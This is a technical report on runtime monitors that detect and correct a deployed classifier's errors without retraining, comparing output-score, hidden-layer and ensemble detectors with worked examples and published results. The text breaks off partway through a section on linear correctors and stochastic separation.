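# Runtime monitors that detect and correct a deployed classifier's errors without retraining

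## What is a runtime monitor, and why use one instead of retraining?

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a trained machine-learning model's predictions while the model is in use and can trigger an action when a prediction looks wrong. This report covers monitors for classifiers, which are models that assign each input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. The monitor runs alongside the classifier without changing it.

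The idea of a runtime monitor comes from safety engineering. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) places monitors within "fault detection, isolation and recovery", a practice familiar from avionics. A traditional monitor applies a rule that an engineer can write down. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mobile robot that must not hit anyone, whose monitor compares the braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle. Nobody can write a comparable rule for whether an image shows a dog. Testing before release helps, but no test covers every situation. The review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) points out that the true labels are often unavailable once the system is running. A monitor for a neural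 network therefore has to estimate from indirect evidence whether an answer is right.

### From a photograph to a label

Suppose a classifier with three classes (cat, dog and rabbit) receives a photograph of a dog. The input is a list of numbers that give the colour of each pixel. Each layer of the network computes a new list from the one before, and the numbers in these new lists are called hidden-layer activations. A final layer turns the last of these lists into one score per class, called a logit, such as 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for rabbit.

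A function called softmax then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so cat gets e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰), or about 0.67, dog gets 0.24 and rabbit 0.09. The classifier outputs the class with the largest value, which here is "cat", the wrong answer.

Softmax only rescales the scores, and the results are often overconfident. Ferreira and colleagues therefore warn against reading 0.67 as "right two times out of three", even though people call these values probabilities.

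### Detector and policy

A monitor for this network (the base classifier) has two parts, a detector and a policy, which its designers can build and change separately. The detector uses the input, the activations, the scores or a combination of these to flag predictions that appear to be wrong. It usually computes how suspicious a prediction is and compares the result with a threshold. The policy determines what happens after a flag, such as sounding an alarm, withholding the answer, handing the case to a person, switching to a simpler and safer behaviour, or replacing the label.

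*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes a current monitor of this kind for safety classifiers, which mark content as safe or unsafe. Its detector consists of small linear models that read the classifier's internal activations and estimate the probability that a verdict is wrong. Its policy is a separate rule that flips the verdict when this probability passes a threshold. A developer could keep the detector and replace the rule with one that sends the case to a human moderator. Researchers have paid far more attention to detectors than to policies. Most of the studies that Ferreira and colleagues surveyed only flag errors and do not cover how to respond to them.

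The separation matters because knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't always identify the right one. It does with two classes, since a wrong "safe" can only be "unsafe". But in the photograph example, a flag on "cat" leaves both dog and rabbit possible, and in a classifier with a thousand classes, a flag leaves 999 candidates.

### What can happen to a prediction

A prediction is right or wrong, and the detector flags it or stays silent, which makes four outcomes. An experiment by Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, supplies a count for each. Their base network locates the runway in images of a landing approach, so it draws a box rather than choosing among classes, but the bookkeeping is the same. They attached three monitors. One compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the approved range, another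 checked image properties such as brightness, and the last compared values near the network's output with values recorded from correct detections. On 2,212 synthetic images, rescaled here to 1,000, the three together produced these results:

| | Monitor flags | Monitor stays silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction wrong | Correct flag: 97 | Missed error: 105 |
| Prediction right | False alarm: 311 | Correct silence: 487 |

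The monitors caught 48% of the errors but rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting 41% at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The network was still wrong on 18% of the images they let through, compared with 20% with no monitor. Some of the false alarms are deliberate, because the position check rejects every image from outside the approved range, including those the network classified correctly. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is too low for safety-critical use.

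If the policy replaces labels, there are three further outcomes to keep apart:

| Base classifier's label | Replacement | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | Repair |
| Right | Wrong | Damage |
| Wrong | Also wrong | One wrong label exchanged for another |

Replacing a flagged label repairs an error only if the label was wrong and the replacement is right, whereas replacing a label after a false alarm always introduces an error. With counts like those in the runway experiment, a policy of replacing every flagged label would introduce 311 errors and repair at most 97. Replacing one wrong label with another doesn't change the number of errors, but it may change their consequences. Ferreira and colleagues observe that mistaking a tree for a street lamp might not alter a vehicle's behaviour, while missing a pedestrian can be catastrophic.

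### Misclassified, unknown and altered inputs

Monitors face several sources of error, and the literature often runs them together.

Classifiers get some ordinary inputs wrong. When Ferreira and colleagues wrote their survey, the best model on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, scored close to 91%, so it misclassified roughly one image in eleven. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set monitors' thresholds, notes that even the training data usually contain examples that the trained classifier gets wrong. For such inputs, the correct label is one the classifier can output, so replacing its answer with another of its labels could in principle correct the error.

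Swapping one label for another cannot correct the answer when an input belongs to none of the classifier's known classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, imagine a cat–dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane. Every label it can give is wrong, so the useful responses are to withhold the answer or pass the case on. Low confidence does not reliably identify such inputs, because the classifier may label the airplane with high confidence if the picture happens to contain features that separate cats from dogs. Inputs from known classes can also receive low confidence. Li and colleagues found that ordinary ImageNet photographs to which several labels apply produce much more uncertain outputs than other ordinary photographs.

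Somebody may also alter an input on purpose to make the classifier fail with high confidence. These are called adversarial inputs. The change may be too small for a person to notice, or it may be physical, like black lines painted on a road so that a car's vision system reads them as a lane. As with an ordinary mistake, the true class is normally still on the classifier's list of classes. Ferreira and colleagues expect adversarial inputs to fool general-purpose monitors as well.

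A classifier can still handle an unfamiliar input correctly. When Dario and colleagues added heavy artificial fog to their images, the runway network failed on 293 out of every 1,000. The monitor that checked image properties caught 281 of these failures, but it also rejected 666 images that the network had processed correctly, because it detected the fog better than it detected errors.

For this reason Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that developers should judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it discards. In their experiments, ranking monitors by how well they detected unfamiliar inputs did not identify the best one for catching errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* defines a good monitor as one that rejects a prediction when the classifier's label differs from the true label and accepts it when the two agree,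 wherever the input came from.

### Reasons to leave the classifier unchanged

Sometimes the people using a classifier can't correct its mistakes by retraining it on better data. For example, a company that uses a classifier through another firm's online service receives labels and perhaps scores, but can't access the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. It can still check the classifier's inputs and outputs.

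Where retraining is possible, it takes more computation than adding a monitor. A standard training run on ImageNet passes about 1.3 million images through the network 90 times. The detector in *Regime-Conditional Verification* has a few thousand trainable parameters for each situation it distinguishes. A separate monitor is also easier to revise. Ferreira and colleagues contrast it with networks that learn to classify and to reject doubtful inputs together, where changing the rejection part means retraining the whole network.

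Avoiding recertification is a weaker reason to use a monitor instead of retraining than it first appears. Article 43 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, requires a high-risk system to undergo a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. In the United States, makers of medical devices generally have to file a new application when a software change could significantly alter safety or effectiveness, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*. Both rules discourage retraining, but the EU rule applies to the whole system, including any monitor. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a change of software architecture as an example of what can make a system count as new, and adding a monitor that replaces labels could well be such a change. Retraining can also avoid a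 new application in the United States. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can describe planned modifications in advance and, once the agency has reviewed the plan, make them without a further submission for each one.

One reason to use a runtime monitor instead of retraining is that retraining introduces new errors. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) called an input that the old model classified correctly and the new model gets wrong a "negative flip". Ricci, Biondi and colleagues measured how common these are in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025). They trained a network on half of the ImageNet classes, then trained a larger one from scratch on all of them, and compared the two on the original half. The error rate fell from 25.55% to 22.32%, but 6.14% of the images were negative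 flips. By subtraction, about 9.4% went from wrong to right. Some training methods reduce negative flips, but the best one they tried in this setting still left 3.49%.

A monitor that swaps labels makes the same kind of trade. It repairs some wrong predictions, which correspond to positive flips, and damages some correct ones, which correspond to negative flips. Its advantage is that it changes only predictions it flags, whereas retraining can change any prediction. The model can still be retrained later, and Ferreira and colleagues suggest using the flagged inputs to help build the next version.

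### A comparison from language models

*Safe Error Correction for Language Models* (Kishore, September 2026) shows the trade-off more starkly, though for language models rather than classifiers. Kishore tried two ways to improve a model that answered only 7 of 60 exam questions correctly. One was LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small additional matrices inside the network's layers. The other was an added module that reads the network's last hidden layer and adjusts the scores from which the model picks its next word.

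| Test | Original model | After LoRA fine-tuning | With the added module |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exam (60 questions) | 11.7% | 83.3% | 53.3% |
| General knowledge (200) | 62.5% | 32.0% | 62.5% |
| Reading comprehension (200) | 72.0% | 55.0% | 72.0% |
| "Car-wash" questions (8) | 75% | 0% | 75% |

The original model got 53 exam questions wrong in Kishore's study. Fine-tuning raised the number of correct answers by 43, and the module raised it by 25. Kishore reports these results as 83.3% and 53.3% of errors fixed, but those percentages are exam scores, which include questions the original model could already answer. Fine-tuning also lowered scores on the other tests by 17 to 75 points, while the module preserved every ability tested.

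The losses on the two larger tests are too big to be chance, but the 75-point loss is based on only eight questions. The gains are harder to interpret because all 60 exam questions appeared word for word in the training data. The comparison is also uneven. The module had about five times as many trainable parameters as the LoRA run, and it was trained with a penalty for straying from the original model's outputs. Kishore lists no such penalty for the LoRA run. The module also has no detector and adjusts every word, so the study illustrates the trade-off but is not evidence of how well runtime monitors work.

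A runtime monitor leaves the base classifier's weights and the calculations inside its layers unchanged, so the system gives the same answers as before when the monitor is switched off. Freezing the weights is not enough, because methods such as LoRA do that but still alter the calculation inside the layers, which changes the model's behaviour. Kishore inserted corrections at the seventh of the model's 35 layers and trained them with preference optimisation, which rewards preferred answers over rejected ones. The general-knowledge score dropped to 13%. That fits the idea that changes inside the layers affect the model's behaviour, but it was a single run on 30 questions, and its logs no longer exist. A monitor may read anything the base classifier computes, and it may itself learn from data, as the detector in *Regime-Conditional Verification* does.

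## How can a monitor recognise a probable error from the network's own signals?

Most detectors use either the base classifier's output or its hidden-layer activations to assess whether a prediction is likely to be wrong. Using the output takes less extra computation, because the classifier produces it anyway.

### Scores from the output

The simplest detector uses the largest softmax value, called the maximum softmax probability. In the photograph example, the classifier gave cat 0.67, dog 0.24 and rabbit 0.09. Subtracting the largest value from 1 gives a suspicion score of 0.33, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.3 would flag the answer. Hendrycks and Gimpel showed in 2016 that this score separates right from wrong predictions much better than chance, and it is still the usual baseline for new detectors.

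Entropy uses all the softmax values. The monitor multiplies each value by its natural logarithm, adds up the results and reverses the sign:

H = −(0.67 ln 0.67 + 0.24 ln 0.24 + 0.09 ln 0.09) ≈ 0.83

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability. With three classes, it peaks at ln 3, about 1.10, when all three are equally likely. Entropy can distinguish predictions that have the same maximum probability. If the classifier had given cat 0.67, dog 0.33 and rabbit 0, the maximum would still be 0.67, but entropy would fall to 0.63 because only one alternative remains.

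Several other scores use the same output. The margin is the gap between the two largest logits, which is 1 in the example. The energy score depends on the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards (adding 10 to every logit leaves the softmax values unchanged). DOCTOR, a method from 2021, estimates the odds of an error from the softmax values.

Researchers usually compare such scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) measured AUROC for a network that classified 92.92% of test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Maximum softmax reached 0.9230 and entropy 0.9233, a negligible difference.

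The entropy monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 and caught three-quarters of the network's errors, but nearly two in three of its flags were false alarms. With a threshold that Gogulapati set on 1,000 labelled images, it accepted 84.82% of the 10,000 test images, and 2.05% of the accepted predictions were wrong. Those percentages imply about 1,518 flags, which caught roughly 534 of the network's 708 errors. These figures come from a single training run.

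### Confident errors

Output scores don't reveal an error when the network's largest softmax value is high. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, looked separately at predictions whose largest softmax value was at least 0.90. There were about 600 in each run, and 15 of them were wrong. A monitor that flagged only predictions below 0.90 would miss all 15.

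Rescaling the output doesn't solve this. Temperature scaling, a common technique, divides every logit by the same constant so that the softmax values match the observed accuracy more closely, but it hardly changes which predictions look more suspicious than others. In Kalita and Singh's tests on convolutional image classifiers, the AUROC was 0.876 both before and after scaling.

The hidden layers might still contain evidence of such errors. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, point out that the maximum discards a lot of information. One of their networks, ViT-B/16, describes each image with 768 activations just before the final layer. Around any given image, a small change to these activations affects the maximum appreciably along only one direction in the 768-dimensional space, and leaves it almost the same along the other 767. Two photographs can therefore both receive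 "cat" at 0.95 while having quite different activations.

### A second network that estimates confidence

ConfidNet, which Corbière and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a small network that takes the activations of the base classifier's last hidden layer and estimates a single, better confidence value. Its training target is the softmax value of the true class. For the dog photograph that the classifier labelled "cat", the target is 0.24, whereas the maximum softmax value is 0.67. When a prediction is right, the two values are the same.

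A true-class value above 0.5 guarantees that the prediction is right, because no other class can have a higher value. A value below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, guarantees that the prediction is wrong, because some other class must have a higher value. Between these thresholds, the prediction may be right or wrong. With three classes and a true-class value of 0.4, for example, the prediction is right if the other values are 0.3 and 0.3, but wrong if they are 0.6 and 0.

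The true class is unknown during use, so ConfidNet has to learn from examples how to estimate this value from the activations. This is difficult when the base classifier fits its training data well, because few of the examples are errors. One traffic-sign network discussed below classified 99.98% of its training images correctly, which leaves about two errors in every 10,000 images.

The extra training has not reliably helped. In 2023, Jaeger and colleagues compared a range of confidence scores, including ConfidNet. According to the summary of their result in *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025), maximum softmax remained the best score across a wide range of datasets and network designs.

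### On/off patterns in a hidden layer

Other monitors compare a new input's activations with those the network produced during training. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes such a monitor for layers that use ReLU, a function that keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The monitor reduces each activation to a single bit, recording a neuron as on (1) if its output is positive and off (0) otherwise.

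To build the monitor, a developer runs the training images through the trained network. For each image the network classifies correctly, the developer stores the on/off pattern of the neurons in a layer near the output, with a separate set of patterns for each class. When the network later labels a new image "stop sign", the monitor checks whether the image's pattern is in the stop-sign set and flags the prediction if it isn't.

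Exact matching flags too many images, because even 40 neurons have about a trillion possible patterns and most correctly classified images will produce a new one. Cheng and colleagues therefore also accept patterns that are close to a stored one. They measure closeness by Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two patterns differ. If the stored pattern is 001, a tolerance of 1 also admits 101, 011 and 000. The monitor would still flag 110, which differs in all three positions.

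The test used German traffic signs and a network with an overall error rate of 3.27%. The monitor covered only the stop sign and recorded a quarter of the 84 neurons in the chosen layer, those with the most influence on the stop-sign score. The last column below is reconstructed from the published percentages, which all match whole-number counts out of 240 images.

| Differences tolerated | Images flagged | Flag precision | Errors among flags, if 240 images |
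| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% | 8 of 79 |
| 1 | 15.00% | 19.44% | 7 of 36 |
| 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% | 7 of 17 |
| 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% | 6 of 11 |

Loosening the match removed 66 of 71 false alarms and lost only two of the eight errors that exact matching caught. But if the reconstruction is right, the best-known result, that more than half of the warnings were real errors, comes from only 11 warnings. With so few, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to four-fifths. Cheng and colleagues also measured it on the validation images their method uses to choose the tolerance, so the share might be lower on new images.

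Loosening the tolerance reduced error detection more on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Raising the tolerance from 0 to 2 increased flag precision from 10.70% to 31.66% but cut the share of errors caught from about 69% to 16%.

Cheng and colleagues argue that such a monitor is easier to certify than a statistical one, because a warning always means that no sufficiently similar pattern occurred among the correctly classified training images. This guarantee covers only similarity to the training data, and the network can still classify a dissimilar image correctly. At a tolerance of 0, it did so for nine out of ten flagged traffic signs.

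### Boxes around activations

An on/off pattern treats an activation of 0.01 and one of 10 as identical. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, kept the magnitudes by recording the range of each neuron's values. Their worked example has two neurons. Four training images of one class, which can stand for "cat", produce these activation pairs:

(0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48), (0.52, 0.48)

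The first neuron's activation ranges from 0.30 to 0.52 and the second's from 0.45 to 0.51. These ranges form a rectangle, or a higher-dimensional box if there are more neurons. If the network labels a new photograph "cat" and its activations are (0.45, 0.47), both values are in range and the monitor accepts the label. If they are (0.45, 0.30), the second value is too low and the monitor flags the label.

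The example has a second class, "dog", whose box runs from 0 to 0.04 on the first activation and from 0.27 to 0.39 on the second. A photograph labelled "cat" with activations (0.02, 0.30) falls outside the cat box and inside the dog box. The box monitor only raises a warning, but SelfChecker, another hidden-layer monitor, also proposes a replacement label.

Boxes take little memory and computation, because for each box the monitor stores only two numbers and makes two comparisons per neuron. The method also isn't limited to ReLU. However, a box can enclose a lot of empty space. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, give an example with five activation pairs in two separate groups. A single box around all five spans 0.1 to 1.0 in the first value and 0.2 to 1.0 in the second, so it accepts (0.5, 0.6), which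 isn't close to any of them. Henzinger and colleagues reduce this problem by grouping nearby points and drawing a smaller box around each group.

Wu and colleagues added a way to measure how much empty space this removes. They divide the large box into a grid and count the cells that the small boxes touch. Here the grid is five by five, and the two small boxes touch 7 of the 25 cells, or 28%. The "resolution" in the method's name refers to this grid.

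Henzinger and colleagues built their monitor to detect inputs from classes the network never learned, and *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) still uses boxes for that purpose. Boxes are less suited to detecting when the network confuses one learned class with another. If a dog photograph produces activations typical of a cat, those activations fall inside the cat box, and the monitor accepts the wrong label.

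### Recording wrong decisions as well as right ones

Wu and colleagues tried to reduce this weakness by also drawing boxes around the activations of misclassified images. A class then has "right" boxes, from images that the network correctly assigned to it, and "wrong" boxes, from images that the network assigned to it by mistake. Suppose the cat class has the "right" box from the example above and a "wrong" box that runs from 0.48 to 0.70 and from 0.40 to 0.50. The monitor can then give three verdicts:

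| Activations of a new "cat" | In a "right" box | In a "wrong" box | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.35, 0.48) | Yes | No | Accept |
| (0.50, 0.48) | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |
| (0.60, 0.45) | No | Yes | Reject |
| (0.90, 0.90) | No | No | Reject |

Many "uncertain" verdicts can mean that the boxes are too large, and smaller boxes would fix this. If the boxes still overlap after being made smaller, the network produces similar activations for its right and wrong answers, and no choice of boxes will separate them well. The approach also needs enough recorded mistakes to draw the "wrong" boxes.

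*SPARDACUS SafetyCage* (Johnsen, Remonato and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent detector that uses probability distributions instead of boxes. For each class and layer, the detector records how often each range of activation values occurs for right and for wrong predictions. A statistical test then estimates how likely a new prediction is to be wrong.

The same research group now uses the name SafetyCage for a broader framework, which Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues describe in *How to build trust in AI systems with misclassification detectors* (2025). A developer can plug in any detector. The developer sets its threshold on labelled data that the base classifier didn't train on, because a network is usually more accurate, and often more confident, on its training data than on new inputs. When the detector flags a prediction, the framework shows a person information to examine,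 such as similar past mistakes or an unusual input value.

Johnsen and colleagues demonstrated three combinations and reported the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for a detector no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

| Task | Detector | Coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | SPARDACUS | 0.48 |
| Heart disease from patient records | DOCTOR | 0.45 |
| Positive or negative film reviews | Maximum softmax | 0.38 |

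All three detectors were informative, but none was close to reliable. Simple accuracy would be misleading here. In the heart-disease example, the detector's verdicts were right 87% of the time, but a monitor that never flagged anything would have scored 85%, because the base classifier was right 85% of the time. The table can't be used to rank the detectors, since each one ran on a different task and none of the test sets had more than 1,000 examples.

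### Which signals work best in recent comparisons

Recent comparisons mostly favour the simple output scores. Shin and Kim tested 20 detectors on networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs, under 77 kinds of distribution shift. Seventy-five were artificial corruptions, such as blur and noise at different strengths, and the other two were a set of unusually difficult photographs and a set of drawings and other renditions. The table gives the average AUROC for six of the detectors on three networks. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, the design behind many current vision models, and the other two are convolutional networks.

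| Detector | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Energy | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| Mahalanobis distance to class averages | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| TrustScore | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

The three distance-based detectors (nearest training images, Mahalanobis and TrustScore) did worse than maximum softmax on every network. Researchers designed most of these methods to find unfamiliar inputs, but a classifier can also make mistakes on familiar-looking ones. Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how activations vary together, did reasonably well on the convolutional networks but worse than chance on the vision transformer. A detector's success on one kind of network is therefore weak evidence that it will work on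 another.

Adding a signal can make a monitor worse. Gogulapati combined two output scores, maximum softmax and entropy, with the distance between an image's activations and the average for its predicted class. Adding the distance lowered the AUROC from 0.9235 to 0.8814. At the same target error rate, the monitor with the distance withheld about 420 more of the 10,000 predictions and still let through slightly more errors. Gogulapati deliberately used a basic distance, so a better one might still help.

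Shin and Kim's own detector, CANARY, is a possible improvement. They found that most distances repeat information already in the softmax values, namely how clearly an image belongs to its predicted class. CANARY therefore discards the 512 directions in which the activations of correctly classified training images vary most. It uses the remaining directions to measure how far a new image lies from correctly classified images of the predicted class. It then combines this distance with maximum softmax, which gets 70% to 95% of the weight.

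The combination matched or beat maximum softmax by AUROC in 379 of 385 tests and was only slightly worse in the other six. The gains were also small, with average AUROC rising by less than 0.001 on ViT-B/16 and by about 0.009 on EfficientNet-B4, where softmax was weakest. Activations seem to contain some extra evidence of errors, but it adds very little on a network whose softmax scores are already good.

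The pattern is similar for DINOv2, a vision model that learned its features without labels. In Shin and Kim's tests, maximum softmax had an average AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.854 for CANARY and 0.855 for the best competing detector.

Output scores differ more in how well they detect errors when the classifier is CLIP, which classifies images by matching them to text descriptions. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.849 for entropy, 0.858 for DOCTOR and 0.690 for energy on photographs of flowers. On aircraft types, where CLIP was right only 24% of the time, entropy and DOCTOR both fell to 0.73 and energy to 0.45. A developer using such a model should therefore compare the scores on their own task before choosing one.

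The vision models in these comparisons date from 2023 or earlier. The results were consistent across several designs, which is a reason to expect maximum softmax or entropy to remain a strong starting point, but they don't show how either performs on the largest vision models of 2026.

### Running the classifier again on altered inputs

A monitor can also make small changes to the input and check whether the predicted label stays the same. Kalita and Singh used six mild edits, including a two-degree rotation, a slight blur and JPEG compression. They combined the share of edits that left the label unchanged with the change in confidence. Across their tests, this consistency score did worse than maximum softmax, with an AUROC of 0.819 against 0.876 on convolutional networks and 0.855 against 0.891 on vision transformers.

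Their explanation starts from the margin. An edit shifts the logits, and the label can flip only if the shift is large enough to close the gap between the top two. They prove that a flip requires

margin ≤ √2 × size of the shift

where the size is the length of the vector of logit changes. The cat prediction has a margin of 1, so no edit that shifts the logits by less than about 0.71 can change it. Predictions with small margins flip easily, but the monitor could have read the margin from the original output without running any edits.

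Checking consistency would improve on using the margin alone if wrong predictions shifted further than correct ones with the same margin. Kalita and Singh tested this and found almost no difference. At a fixed margin, the size of the shift predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, where 0.5 is chance. The edits also made classification 8 to 15 times slower.

Deliberate attacks are an exception, because the attacker manipulates the output that softmax scores depend on. For attacks that changed each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range, consistency separated attacked from clean images with an AUROC of 0.83. Maximum softmax scored 0.37, which is worse than chance, because attacked images tended to receive higher confidence than clean ones. An attacker who knows about the consistency check can evade it, but Kalita and Singh found that evading it made the attack succeed much less often.

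*RAT* (2025) reports a more favourable result for ordinary errors. Its score estimates the smallest input change that flips the label, using changes computed to push the network towards another answer. It beat the maximum-softmax baseline on many benchmarks. Targeted changes may reveal more than a fixed set of mild edits, so Kalita and Singh's result shouldn't count against every method of this kind.

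### Comparing the answer with other classifiers

*Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) presents SPROUT, a monitor that uses signals beyond the base classifier's own. SPROUT treats the classifier as a black box, so it needs the probabilities but not the activations. It can use nine uncertainty measures, which a separate small model combines into a decision to accept or reject each prediction.

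The version for images uses five measures:

- the maximum softmax probability
- entropy
- agreement with one other network, VGG11
- agreement with a group of five other networks
- the error that an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild its input, makes when it reconstructs the image

Khokhar and colleagues trained the combining model on the right and wrong predictions of six networks on three image datasets, then tested it on a fourth dataset. So in principle, a developer can reuse the combining model on a new task, but would still have to train the other networks for it.

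SPROUT caught nearly all errors on CIFAR-10 but only a small share on images of flowers and facial expressions. When AlexNet, an older image classifier, was tested on photographs of food, SPROUT caught about 80% of its errors, reducing accepted errors from 16.69% to 3.28% of all inputs.

Agreement with the group of other networks accounted for 48% of the total importance in the combining model, compared with 18% for maximum softmax and 15% for entropy. This suggests that the other networks' predictions contain information that the base classifier's own output lacks. However, Khokhar and colleagues compared SPROUT with having no monitor, not with a softmax threshold that rejects the same number of predictions. Their results therefore don't show how many more errors the additional networks catch than such a threshold would.

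The comparison networks may also be better at the task than the classifier being monitored. On one network-intrusion dataset, a logistic regression classifier was wrong 22.63% of the time. SPROUT rejected 22.64% of the classifier's predictions and let no errors through, which is almost perfect detection, but the monitor uses several stronger classifiers for this kind of data. If those classifiers can identify nearly every mistake, replacing the logistic regression with one of them would probably be better than rejecting more than a fifth of its answers.

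### Requirements and blind spots

Which detector a developer can use depends partly on what they can access. If an online service returns only labels, the developer cannot use softmax scores or hidden-layer monitors. They could still compare the labels with those from their own classifier, or resubmit altered inputs if they can afford the extra requests.

| Detector | Access | Data for setup | Extra work per input | Errors it tends to miss |
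| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax, entropy | Output probabilities | Labelled data for the threshold | Negligible | Confident errors |
| ConfidNet | Last hidden layer | Labelled data to train a small network | One small network | Kinds of error that are rare in its training data |
| On/off patterns | A ReLU layer | Labelled training data | One lookup; practical up to about 200 neurons | Errors with a familiar pattern |
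| Boxes | One or more hidden layers | Labelled training data | Two comparisons per neuron per box | Errors inside the predicted class's box |
| Resolution boxes | One or more hidden layers | Recorded right and wrong decisions | As for boxes, with two sets | Errors found only in "right" boxes |
| SPARDACUS | Hidden layers | Held-out right and wrong decisions | Comparison with stored distributions | Errors with activations typical of right answers |
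| CANARY | Last hidden layer and output | Training images and a labelled validation set | About 50 microseconds; 0.6 GB of memory on ImageNet | Errors that look typical of the wrong class |
| Consistency under edits | Input and output | Labelled data for the threshold | Six more runs of the classifier | Wrong answers that stay the same |
| SPROUT (images) | Input and output probabilities | Labelled data for the other networks and the combining model | About five times the classification time | Errors that the other networks share |

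Some errors can't be detected from the base classifier's activations and scores. If a dog photograph produces the same values as a typical cat photograph, any detector that reads only those values will treat it as a correct "cat". Shin and Kim acknowledge this limit for CANARY and suggest adding signals from outside the hidden layers, such as measurements on the raw image. Another classifier can also help if it doesn't make the same mistake.

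## How can a monitor learn from a classifier's recorded mistakes?

A developer who has a labelled record of a classifier's right and wrong decisions can train a monitor to tell them apart. Resolution boxes and SPARDACUS use such records. *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* (Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues, 2018) describes a more general version, called a corrector. Its detector is a second classifier that separates risky situations from safe ones, and its policy is a new decision rule for the risky ones.

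Gorban and colleagues want a corrector to be simple, to leave correct decisions unchanged, to learn in one pass, and to fix new mistakes without undoing earlier fixes. Developers can also stack correctors by treating the base classifier and its first corrector as a new system, adding a second corrector to it, and so on. One corrector can handle several mistakes if they are similar.

### Drawing a plane between right and wrong

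The simplest corrector computes a weighted sum of the network's activations and flags a prediction when the sum passes a threshold. With two activations, the threshold is a straight line on a graph, with errors on one side and correct predictions on the other. With three, it is a plane, and below we call it a plane for any number of activations.

Gorban and colleagues choose the weights with Fisher's linear discriminant, which needs only one calculation. It compares the average activations of right and wrong decisions, and gives more weight to activations that vary little within each group. If the activations vary independently, the weight for each one is

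weight = (average when wrong − average when right) / (variance when wrong + variance when right)

Suppose correct "cat" decisions have average activations of (0.40, 0.48) and wrong ones (0.60, 0.45), and the summed variances are 0.02 and 0.003. The weights are 0.20 / 0.02 = 10 and −0.03 / 0.003 = −10. The average correct decision scores 10 × 0.40 − 10 × 0.48 = −0.8, and the average wrong one scores 1.5. A threshold halfway between them is 0.35. A new "cat" with activations (0.55, 0.47) scores 0.8, which is above the threshold, so the corrector flags it. When activations vary together, the method uses their full covariance matrix instead of separate variances.

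### Why a single mistake is easy to isolate

Gorban, Burton and colleagues (2016) showed in *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems* that when there are many activations, one plane can often cut off a mistake without also cutting off many right decisions. They call this result stochastic separation.

In a simple example, points are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1, and one is marked as an error. A plane is placed 0.8 from the centre, at right angles to the line from the centre through the error. In two dimensions, the ball is a disc and the plane is a line that cuts off about 5% of the area, so roughly 500 of 10,000 points would be beyond it. In 50 dimensions, the plane cuts off at most four trillionths of the volume. Almost all points also lie more than 0.8 from the centre, so the marked error is very likely to be beyond the plane. The probability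 of separating it from a billion other points is about 0.996.

Gorban and colleagues also simulated 10,000 points at a time from two other distributions. For each point, they took the plane through it at right angles to the line from the centre, and checked whether all the other points lay on the same side of the plane as the centre.

| Dimensions | Separable points, even spread in a cube | Separable points, normal distribution |
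| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 27% | 16% |
| 20 | 95% | 77% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 98% |

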